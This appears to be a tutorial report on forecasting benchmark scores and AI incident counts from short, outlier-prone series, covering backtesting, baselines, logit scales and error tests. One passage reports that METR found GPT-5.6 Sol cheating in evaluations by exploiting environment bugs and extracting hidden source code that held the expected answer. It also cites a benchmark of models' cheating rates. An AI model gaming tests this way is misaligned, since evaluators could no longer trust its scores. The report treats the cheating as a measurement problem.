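# Forecasting short, outlier-prone series: benchmark scores and AI incident counts

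## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Time series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past ones. Shops use it for sales, grid operators for electricity demand and health agencies for epidemics. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence. This report covers forecasts of benchmark scores and AI incident counts. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers compare AI models. AI incidents are events in which an AI system did harm, and the counts come from public databases.

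Benchmark scores and AI incident counts are both awkward to forecast. A benchmark may yield only a dozen useful results before the best models approach full marks, and an incident database may hold a handful of cases of a given type per year. Either series may also contain one value far from all the others. People often fit a smooth curve to such data and forecast from the curve. It is far from obvious that the curve gives better forecasts than the raw numbers do, and with so few numbers this is hard to test.

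### Time series, origin and horizon

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity in time order. Forecasting one assumes that patterns in its past will continue, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) state at the start of *Forecasting*, a long review of the field. They add that nobody expects a forecast to match the future value exactly. A forecast can be a single expected number (a point forecast), a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability (a prediction interval), or a whole probability distribution.

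The worked examples use the practice series, a small set of invented benchmark scores for readers to try each method on by hand. Each number is the score, in percent, of the best model released in a given quarter.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 20 | 24 | 27 | 31 | 50 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| Change | | +4 | +3 | +4 | +19 | −12 | +4 | +3 | +4 | +3 |

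The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon, which textbooks such as *Introduction to Forecasting* write as *h*, is how many periods beyond the origin the forecast reaches. Someone forecasting quarter 10 at the end of quarter 8 has an origin of 8 and a horizon of 2. That person may use the scores from 20 to 45 but not the 49, even though it is in the table.

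To test a method on past data, a forecaster picks an old date as the origin, hides everything after it, makes the forecast and compares it with what happened. Doing this from one origin after another is a backtest. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, recommends several origins because an outlier or a jump in level can make a poor method look better than a good one at a single origin. This happens in the practice series with two crude methods: persistence, which repeats the last value, and the plain average of all values so far. From quarter 5, persistence gives 50 for the next quarter and the average gives 30.4. The true score is 38, so persistence misses by 12 points and the average by 7.6. A test from quarter 5 alone would wrongly favor the average, which does worse than persistence from every other origin after the first. From quarter 9, for example, the average misses by 15.8 points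 and persistence by 3.

### What "short" and "outlier-prone" mean

A short series here has roughly 5 to 30 points. The upper figure matches a rule of thumb in the SAS software manual *ARIMA Procedure*, which calls for at least 30 observations and warns of poor estimates with fewer. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in *Fitting models to short time series* on his blog Hyndsight, finds "no justification whatever" for the number 30. He argues that the number of points a model needs depends on how noisy the data are and how many parameters (numbers estimated from the data) the model has. Standard estimation needs more observations than parameters, and even then the fitted model may forecast badly.

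Hyndman also had a program choose an ARIMA model for each of the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, a well-known forecasting contest. It chose a model with no parameters for 32 series, one parameter for 95, two for 15 and three for 2. Series this short can't support all the available methods, and an elaborate model will often reduce to something very close to a simple rule. Short series also make testing harder, because observations held back for a test can't be used to fit the model.

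An outlier is a value far from what the rest of the series suggests, whatever its cause. Petropoulos and colleagues describe two conflicting attitudes to outliers. In some work the outlier is what matters most, because it may reveal fraud or a disease outbreak, and in other work it is a fault in the data, such as a typing error or a duplicate. In AI data, an outlying benchmark score may come from a scoring mistake, from test questions in the model's training data, or from a real advance. An outlying incident count may reflect one widely reported scandal or a real wave of harm. A series is outlier-prone if a forecaster should expect it to contain an outlier, and in a series of ten points a single outlier is a tenth of the evidence.

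An outlier's position matters as much as its size. Petropoulos and colleagues report that outliers do the most damage at the forecast origin. An ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past values, with the largest weights on those nearest the origin.

The outlier in the practice series is quarter 5, which is easy to see once all ten scores are known. The score rises by 3 or 4 points every quarter, except for the jump to 50 in quarter 5 and the drop after it. A straight line from 31 in quarter 4 to 38 in quarter 6 passes through 34.5 in quarter 5, so the actual score of 50 is 15.5 points above the line.

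A forecaster at quarter 5 cannot know any of this. The only scores available are 20, 24, 27, 31 and 50, and at least three continuations are compatible with them. *What is this all about?*, a set of university course notes, distinguishes these continuations by the share of the jump that survives from each period to the next. If none survives, the 50 was a one-off, and the old trend of about 3.7 points a quarter leads to roughly 38 in quarter 6. If all of it survives, the series has undergone a level shift, a jump after which it stays at its new height, and the same trend leads to about 54. If only part survives, the jump is a temporary change, which fades gradually; if half survives each quarter, the next score is about 46. The five scores alone give little reason to prefer one of these forecasts. Outside information might, such as news that the developer of the quarter 5 model had published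 a training method that others could copy.

### Three forecasting questions

"Where will AI be on this benchmark next year?" can mean two different things, and forecasting incidents is a third question. The three series behave differently, so a method's success on one is only weak evidence that it will work on the others.

Forecasting a benchmark usually means forecasting how high the best score by any model will go. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does this using only frontier models, those that no earlier model outscored. It fits an S-shaped curve through their scores, since a score cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. After backtests on six general benchmarks, the paper turns to three tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps: SWE-Bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. A series of the best score so far, called a record series, never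 falls and stays flat until a new model beats the record. The practice series is not a record series, because it falls from 50 to 38. A record series for the same results would stay at 50 from quarter 5 to quarter 9 and rise to 52 in quarter 10.

Someone choosing a model to deploy needs a different forecast, of how one fixed model will perform on newer material. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) builds series for this purpose by sorting the items of 12 datasets by date (patents from 2006 to 2024, for example, or questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020) and calculating each model's accuracy for every year or month of items. Its main study covers 19 open-source models. Accuracy in these series changes as the world described by the test items changes, and it can rise or fall. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on later items in a task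 of predicting scientific citations and better on later items in the news task. These histories can also be short, since the paper accepts a period for forecasting once it has at least five years or twelve months of unbroken history. The series lack the sudden leaps that new models bring, so success in forecasting them does not show that the same method can forecast records.

The remaining question is how many AI incidents a database will record, which is not the same as how much harm AI will do. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that a raw count combines: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much people use the systems, and how likely an incident is to be noticed and reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws the same distinction for the rising monthly counts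 in the OECD's incident monitor. For example, suppose that use of a system doubles in a year, harm per use halves, and the share of incidents reaching the database grows by half. The recorded count rises by 50 percent, although total harm has not changed.

Counts of one incident type can also be very low. Abraham and colleagues examined incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on press reports. They found 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57 percent of the months had none. The average reporting delay was 170 days. Counts for recent months are therefore too low until the late reports arrive, and most forecasting methods rely most heavily on those months.

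### The approaches under comparison

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The form most relevant here models the changes from one period to the next instead of the values themselves. It forecasts the next change from recent changes and its own recent forecast errors, then adds the result to the last value. "Raw" ARIMA takes the recorded values as they are, so the outlier in the practice series produces two unusual changes, +19 and −12, alongside seven ordinary ones of 3 or 4 points.

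Exponential smoothing is an average of past values that gives older values steadily less weight. Petropoulos and colleagues trace it to 1944, when Robert G. Brown used a mechanical computing device to help aim fire at submarines, and they still regard it as hard to beat. The simplest version needs only a starting value and one setting for how fast the weights shrink. Other versions add a trend.

The last approach smooths the series, then fits ARIMA to the smoothed version. LOWESS, also spelled LOESS, builds its curve from many local fits, each of which uses only nearby points and gives the nearest ones the most weight. A smoothing spline is a single flexible curve that balances closeness to the data against smoothness. *StructuralDecompose* (2025), which presents a software package for splitting series into their components, describes both as flexible alternatives to moving averages. In exponential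 smoothing the smoothed value is itself the forecast, whereas here LOWESS and splines only smooth the past data, and ARIMA makes the forecast.

*Déjà vu* (2019), which forecasts a series by finding similar ones, first smooths the series with LOESS, on the grounds that this removes outliers and noise and can supply a more representative last value to start from. An outlier does the most harm when it is the last value. If the 50 in quarter 5 of the practice series is replaced by 34.5, adding the usual 3.5 points gives a forecast of 38 for quarter 6, which is exactly right.

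But the 34.5 came from the line between quarters 4 and 6, so it used the value to be forecast. Using information from after the origin in a forecast is called leakage. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) avoids it by fitting its smoothing splines only within a moving window of past values, and notes that heavier smoothing can also shrink real peaks. At quarter 5, such a smoother has no later values to show whether the score will fall back from 50. Flattening the 50 makes the forecast much more accurate if the jump was a one-off, but if it was a level shift, the forecast of 38 is about 16 points too low.

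## Turning benchmark results into a series

ARIMA and exponential smoothing need evenly spaced values that are measured the same way throughout. Benchmark results rarely meet these requirements because developers release models on irregular dates, evaluators correct their tests, and one model can have several scores on the same test. Forecasters should decide how to handle these problems before they see any forecasts. Otherwise, they can easily choose the version of the data that makes their preferred method look best.

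### Which models to count

The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes a table with each model's release date and index. A forecaster could build a series from every model in the table, from one developer's models, or only from the models that set a record.

Averaging all the models released each month mixes progress with which models happened to come out. The table's four models from May 2026 average 152.3 and its seven from June average 151.4, even though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June. A series of one developer's models is cleaner, but it can also fall for reasons that have little to do with progress. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, after Fable 5, and Opus 5 has a lower index of 161.6.

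Record-setting models are the natural choice for forecasting the best score, but the forecaster still has to specify which group of models the records come from. Epoch AI finds that the records of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

A record series moves in steps, and a fluke step lasts until another model scores higher. In the practice series, a forecaster at the end of quarter 9 who looks only at records sees four changes of zero in a row, as if progress had stopped, although new models gained 11 points between quarters 6 and 9. The record series also omits the drop from 50 to 38, which is the best evidence that the 50 was unusual.

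One way around this is to forecast the next model's score and compare it with the current record. At the end of quarter 9, the latest score of 49 plus the usual 3.5 points gives 52.5. This is above the record of 50, so the forecast for the record is 52.5, and the true value is 52. At the end of quarter 6, the same rule gives 41.5 for the next model, so the forecast for the record stays at 50, which is correct.

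Luck also raises records when no single score looks odd. Suppose five models, each of which would solve 15 percent of problems in the long run, take a test of 48 problems. If every problem were an independent draw, the standard deviation of a score would be √(0.15 × 0.85 / 48), or about 5.2 points. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected record is about 21 percent. Testing ten such models raises the expected record to about 23 percent, even though none of them is better than the first five.

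Real models tend to solve the same problems each time, so the true effect is probably smaller than this. It is still visible in results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 percent, beating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem out of 48, a difference Epoch AI calls not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but solved only four problems in both.

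Every model in the series has to get the same number of attempts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in the easier FrontierMath tiers in one run, but 46 percent at least once in 32 runs. Both figures are legitimate, but a series that switched from one to the other would show a 17-point jump for the same model.

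### Irregular release dates

Thirteen reasoning models set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, with gaps of 16 to 104 days between records. A monthly series has no new record in 9 of its 22 months, while a quarterly series has at least one in every quarter. The record at the end of each quarter is as follows.

| Quarter | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q4 | 2025 Q1 | 2025 Q2 | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
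|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 136.6 | 142.7 | 144.6 | 147.5 | 150.0 | 155.1 | 158.6 | 162.5 |

The monthly grid has more points, but it still contains only thirteen records. A common way to fill the empty months is to carry the last value forward. This is accurate for a record series, because the record did not change in those months. But it puts nine zeros among the 21 monthly changes, so a persistence forecast will be exactly right in nine months when nobody set a record. For a series of new models' scores, carrying values forward invents data, because no new model was scored in those months.

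Drawing a straight line between known values does more damage. The index was 142.7 in December 2024 and 144.6 in March 2025, so interpolation puts it at about 143.3 in January and 144.0 in February. Both estimates depend on the March result, so using them in a forecast made in January or February is leakage. Interpolation also makes the three monthly changes identical, and an ARIMA model that predicts each change from the one before will find a strong pattern that the interpolation created.

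It is better to choose periods long enough that few are empty, or to avoid the grid. A trend line fitted to the release dates, like Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, needs no grid. Some ARIMA software can also skip missing values. For the index, quarters seem sensible, although they leave only eight observations. A forecaster working in the middle of a quarter should leave that quarter out, since its record may still rise. The record for the second quarter of 2026 was 161.7 at the end of April and 162.5 by the end of June.

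A missing score may also mean only that nobody has run the test. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, warns in its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model well after release and that it skips some models entirely. The relevant date for a backtest is the score's publication date, because a forecaster could not have used the score before then.

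### New questions and new test setups

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* covers the original 50 problems, 48 of them private. The record on that set rose to 13 percent, then 19, then 31 in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and then 38 in its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI replaced the set after an audit. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed, which leaves 43. That same day, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a score of 88 percent for Claude Fable 5 on the new set.

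Joining the two sets produces a jump from 38 to 88, only part of which is progress. For a rough estimate, suppose that no model could get credit for any of the 19 faulty problems. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solved problems would then all be among the 31 sound ones, for a score of about 58 percent. The correction alone would add about 20 points, and better models the remaining 30. The assumption is probably too strong, since models may have received credit for some faulty problems. *The Epoch Brief* reports only that scores on the new set are higher across the board and that the ranking of models is similar.

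Running the old models on the new test removes the guesswork. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcements, reports that Epoch AI has rerun a selection of notable models. Where such reruns exist, the forecaster should use them and discard the old scores. Where they do not, the forecaster should be wary of working out an average conversion from the models run on both tests and applying it to the rest.

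METR's experience suggests caution about joining results from different versions of a benchmark. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human needs) that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, so no single conversion factor fits all four. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or growth of about 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. METR changed the tasks again in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that take people far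 longer and some that are more open-ended.

The harness can also change while the questions stay the same. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, for example, what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

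These two scores also come from different reasoning settings, 62.7 from "max" and 99.9 from "high", because ARC Prize quotes the best score on each harness. With both harnesses at "max", the scores are 62.7 and 98.6, a gap of about 36 points. At "low", they are 17.5 and 98.0, a gap of about 80 points. Because the gap changes with the reasoning setting, a forecaster can't convert scores from one harness to the other by adding a constant.

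TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8 percent, Astra scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores without any change to the model. If that ratio held for GPT-5.6 Sol, its 7.8 percent would rise to about 23 percent on a harness with those two settings.

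ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, and a forecaster should keep them as two series. The Standard harness suits comparisons between developers, and the adapter suits questions about what a model can do with its maker's tools. Developers' own test results, such as the 98 percent OpenAI announced for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, also belong in a separate series. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's FrontierMath figures may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI may have used a stronger setup, more computing power or a different subset of problems.

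### Percent, logit or logarithm

A straight-line forecast of a benchmark score can exceed the maximum of 100 percent. The practice series rises from 20 to 52 over nine quarters, an average of 3.56 points a quarter. A line continued at that rate reaches 101.8 percent in quarter 24.

The usual remedy is to forecast the logit of the score. The logit of a score *p*, written as a fraction, is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It is 0 at 50 percent, grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, and falls without limit as *p* approaches 0. A logit *x* converts back to a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The logit is −1.386 for a score of 0.20 and 0.080 for a score of 0.52, so the average logit gain in the practice series is 0.163 a quarter. Continuing that gain and converting back gives these forecasts.

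| Quarter | 11 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percent | 55.6 | 66.2 | 87.6 | 101.8 |
| Straight line in logits | 56.0 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

The choice between the two matters mainly for long forecasts and for scores near the top. In the middle of the range, they differ by less than half a point one quarter ahead.

A score of 100 percent has no finite logit, so analysts often use ln((*k* + ½) / (*n* − *k* + ½)) for *k* correct answers out of *n*. On the 41 private problems of the corrected Tier 4, going from 20 to 21 correct answers raises this value by 0.095, while going from 40 to 41 raises it by 1.12, about twelve times as much. One lucky answer near full marks can therefore look like a large improvement. The formula also assumes that 100 percent is attainable. If none of the 19 faulty problems in the original Tier 4 could earn credit, the highest possible score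 was 31 out of 50, or 62 percent, and a logit forecast would have been based on too high a ceiling.

The logarithm is the natural scale for quantities with no ceiling, such as METR's time horizon. On a log scale, growth that doubles at a steady pace becomes a straight line, and an error that multiplies all the values by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. This is consistent with *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026). Plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

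Equal steps on a log scale need not be equally hard, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human completion time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Rapid progress through the first range may not signal a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's index needs neither scale, since it has no fixed maximum and its records have risen roughly in a straight line.

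### Judging an unusual score

An unusual score can come from a recording error, a change in measurement, cheating or real progress. Statistical tests can sort outliers by the shape they leave in the series, but finding the cause requires the evaluators' logs and notes.

Recording errors are common enough to check for first. In July 2025 Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a score of 2 percent on Tier 4, but network errors and timeouts had disrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong. Grok 4 got one problem right and could have got as many as nine, or 19 percent. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader and regraded earlier runs, including GPT-5 Pro's. Forecasters should correct a value if someone has rerun or regraded the test, and otherwise keep it with a flag and the possible range. However, corrections can leak later information into a backtest. A backtest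 that starts from December 2025 should use the scores as they stood that month, so it helps to save dated copies of the data.

If the evaluator's changelog shows a new budget, harness or problem set on the date of the jump, the score belongs to a new series. In November 2025 Epoch AI began allowing ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per problem. When it tested GPT-5 on the easier tiers with the new limit, the score rose from 25 to 29 percent. Some of those four points may be luck, but they match a typical quarter's gain in the practice series.

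Cheating is the hardest of the four to deal with. For example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its usual setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

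| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first treatment is too harsh if the model could have solved the tasks honestly, and the last is too generous if it could not. Discarding is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a horizon this high. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or some 600 days of progress at 131 days per doubling, and it comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule.

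METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Those scores are not independent evidence, because OpenAI made the model and had to approve METR's post. Epoch AI's index supports the conclusion, with scores of 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5.

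The 11.3-hour figure should go into the forecast series with a flag, because METR applied the same rule to the other models. The forecaster should repeat the forecast with 71 hours and without the data point, and report all three forecasts if they differ. The 270-hour figure is beyond what METR's tasks can measure and should stay out. Even a constant rule will affect models differently, because their cheating rates differ so much. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that rates on a new benchmark, CheatBench, range from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok.

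METR's appeal to the trend was reasonable for judging one model's risk, but using the trend to clean a series is circular. If forecasters drop points for being far from the trend, the remaining points will fit it, and every method that extrapolates the trend will look better than it is. A score far from the trend is worth investigating, but its distance alone never justifies dropping it.

Real progress usually shows up in other evidence too. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems, so when GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19 to 31 percent, Epoch AI checked whether that access had given it an advantage. The model solved 18 percent of those 28 problems and 50 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what prior exposure would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38 percent, so the higher level lasted. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to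 have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI's rules allow models to look up papers, so the answer counts, and a forecaster should keep it.

The practice series has no logs or held-back problems to check the 50 in quarter 5 against. The worked examples therefore keep that value as recorded and apply each method with no explanation for it.

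## Setting up the test and the simple baselines

Forecasters should decide how to handle the data and score the forecasts before they choose a forecasting method. On a short series with an outlier, reasonable scoring rules can rank the same two methods differently. It is best to write down in advance which periods to forecast, how far ahead, which measure of error to use, and which simple methods any other method has to beat.

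Published work often falls short of this. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) say in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that they regularly find misleading comparison methods in papers at top AI conferences, including some that won best paper awards. Other papers offer plots of a few series as proof of accuracy, but even honest plots can mislead. Persistence forecasts made one quarter ahead are the scores shifted one quarter to the right, so they look close on a chart even where the vertical gap is 19 points.

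### The backtest, step by step

The backtest takes every method through the same six steps.

1. Choose the series, its scale (percent or logit, for example) and the horizon *h*.
2. Choose the first origin *m*, late enough for every method in the comparison to have the data it needs.
3. Give each method only the values up to the origin. Redo all preparation, including any smoothing, on those values alone, to avoid leakage.
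4. Forecast the value *h* periods ahead, then record the error and whether the prediction interval contained the true value.
5. Move the origin forward one period, fit each method again with the extra value, and repeat until the data run out.
6. Summarize the errors with the measure chosen in advance, using the same periods for every method.

A series of *n* values yields *n* − *h* − *m* + 1 test forecasts, where *h* is the horizon and *m* is the first origin. With ten quarters and a first origin of 4, a one-quarter horizon gives six forecasts and a four-quarter horizon gives three. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends matching the test horizon to the one that users need, so shortening the horizon just to get more test points is a poor choice.

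The fitting data in step 5 grow with each origin, which is called an expanding window. A rolling window would drop the oldest value each time. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners prefer an expanding window for short series because it uses the whole history. The R function tsCV automates the procedure, and its settings include a horizon and an optional rolling window (R Documentation, *Time series cross-validation*).

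Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a different test, k-fold cross-validation, for many short series. It hides randomly chosen values and predicts them from the rest, including later ones, which wastes less data. However, the evidence for it covers only stationary series, whose statistical behavior stays the same over time, and models that predict each value from a fixed number of previous ones. The practice series has a trend, and exponential smoothing needs its values in order, so the backtest is the safer common test here.

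A backtest cannot measure the error from a kind of change that has not happened yet. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series will have a level shift in the future but had none in the past, even a careful backtest will grossly underestimate the forecast error.

### Persistence and drift

Writing *y*ₜ for the value at the origin and *ŷ*ₜ₊ₕ for the forecast *h* periods later, the formula for persistence is

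*ŷ*ₜ₊ₕ = *y*ₜ

Drift adds the average change so far for each period ahead:

*ŷ*ₜ₊ₕ = *y*ₜ + *h* × (*y*ₜ − *y*₁) / (*t* − 1)

As *Introduction to Forecasting* explains, this amounts to drawing a line from the first observation to the last and extending it.

These baselines are simple but strong. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each change is an independent random draw with an average of zero, persistence is the best possible forecast and anything that beats it does so by luck. A short history makes it hard to tell whether the average change is zero, and *Simple forecasting models* notes that simulated random walks often show trends that look significant. A sensible test therefore includes both baselines. Drift is more plausible for benchmark scores, since developers work to raise them.

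The one-step forecasts for the practice series are as follows. Each error is the actual score minus the forecast.

| Quarter | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 50 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| Persistence forecast | 31 | 50 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 49 |
| Persistence error | 19 | −12 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Drift forecast | 34.7 | 57.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| Drift error | 15.3 | −19.5 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

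The outlier makes the drift forecast for quarter 6 worse in two ways. It is the starting point, and it raises the average change from 3.7 points to 7.5. It has no effect on forecasts from quarter 7 on, because the drift formula uses only the first and last values.

### Measuring the errors

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the sum of the errors, ignoring their signs, divided by the number of forecasts. It is 45 / 6 = 7.5 points for persistence and 37 / 6, or about 6.2 points, for drift, which makes drift look about 18 percent better.

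But two of the six errors, those for quarters 5 and 6, make up 69 percent of persistence's total absolute error and 94 percent of drift's. The median absolute error, the middle value when the errors are sorted by size, hardly depends on them. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, depends on them even more than the MAE does.

| Measure | Persistence | Drift |
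|---|---|---|
| MAE | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Median absolute error | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| RMSE | 9.6 | 10.1 |

Drift is slightly better by the mean, six times better by the median, and slightly worse by the RMSE. The median describes an ordinary quarter, in which drift is almost exactly right, while the RMSE puts the most weight on drift's 19.5-point miss in quarter 6. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest squared errors when capturing outliers matters and medians when the measure should resist them. They also advise choosing one main measure and using others as a check. The worked examples use the MAE as the main measure and report the median beside it.

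An MAE of 6 points means little without knowing how much the series usually moves. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error that one-step persistence made in the data before the test, called the in-sample data:

MASE = MAE / (average of |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁| over the in-sample data)

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard measure for comparing accuracy across several series. The changes over the first four quarters of the practice series are 4, 3 and 4, which average 3.67. Dividing persistence's mean absolute error of 7.5 by this average gives a MASE of 2.05, compared with 1.68 for drift.

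Persistence itself has a MASE of 2.05 on this test, and drift beats it, so a MASE above 1 does not mean "worse than persistence" here, though it is often read that way. The scores are high because the in-sample quarters were calm and the test quarters were not. If the test started one quarter later, the jump of 19 would move into the in-sample data, and persistence's MASE would fall to 0.69. The ratio of drift's MAE to persistence's MAE over the same test quarters is much steadier, at 0.82 with the earlier start and 0.83 with the later one, so it is the better summary for a single series. The MASE is also undefined when the in-sample data never change, which can easily happen with a record series. For horizons beyond one period, the MASE's denominator should use persistence errors at the same horizon, since forecasting one period ahead is easier.

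Prediction intervals need a different measure, coverage, which is the fraction of true values that fall inside their intervals. It should be close to the stated probability. One can build a crude interval by hand by adding the smallest and largest changes so far to the last score. If the changes came in random order and no two were equal, the next change would fall within the range of *k* earlier ones with probability (*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1). That is 50 percent for a forecast made from quarter 4 (*k* = 3) and 78 percent for one made from quarter 9 (*k* = 8).

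| Quarter | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 34–35 | 53–69 | 26–57 | 30–61 | 33–64 | 37–68 |
| Actual score | 50 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| Inside? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The intervals are poor, even though their coverage of 4 out of 6 closely matches the 4.01 hits expected from the six probabilities. The two misses are 15 points each, and the four successes come from intervals 31 points wide around a series that was moving by 3 or 4 points. A forecaster should report the average width along with the coverage.

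### How little six forecasts can prove

Four hits out of six would also be consistent with intervals whose true coverage is very different. Intervals with 80 percent coverage would get four or fewer hits about 34 percent of the time, and intervals with 50 percent coverage would get four or more hits about as often. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle that the sample size is the number of exceedances, meaning values that fall beyond the forecast limit, and the practice series has two.

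Comparing the MAEs of two methods is no easier. The usual tool is the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the difference between the two methods' losses (here, absolute errors) in each period, averages these differences, and divides the average by its estimated standard error. For small samples, *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) multiplies the result by a correction due to Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, where *N* is the number of forecasts:

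√((*N* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*N*) / *N*)

For the practice series, the differences in absolute error (persistence minus drift) are 3.7, −7.5, 3.6, 2.3, 3.6 and 2.4, and they average 1.34 points. Multiplying the uncorrected statistic of 0.82 by the correction, √(5/6) = 0.91, gives 0.75. It would have to exceed 2.57 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With the same scatter, drift would need an average lead of about 4.6 points to reach that threshold, which is more than half of persistence's error.

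If drift's long-run advantage really is 1.34 points, a test with six forecasts would detect it only about one time in ten. An 80 percent chance of detection would take about 85 quarters, or 21 years. Both figures assume independent, normally distributed differences, which is optimistic for a series with an outlier. *Forecasting in the Fog* describes even its 204 to 208 forecasts as modest for this test and applies the correction for that reason.

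The outlier can also reduce the test's power. Drift is ahead in five quarters and behind in one, and *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) warns that the test can lose all its power when the advantage changes sign and the gains and losses cancel out. Counting wins avoids the influence of the single large loss, but five wins out of six is still not significant, because a method with even odds of beating persistence each quarter would win at least five of six 11 percent of the time. Only winning all six would be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, and with five test quarters even winning all five would not be.

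With six forecasts, we would expect an insignificant result whether or not drift is better, so this result is very weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

### Tuning on the test quarters

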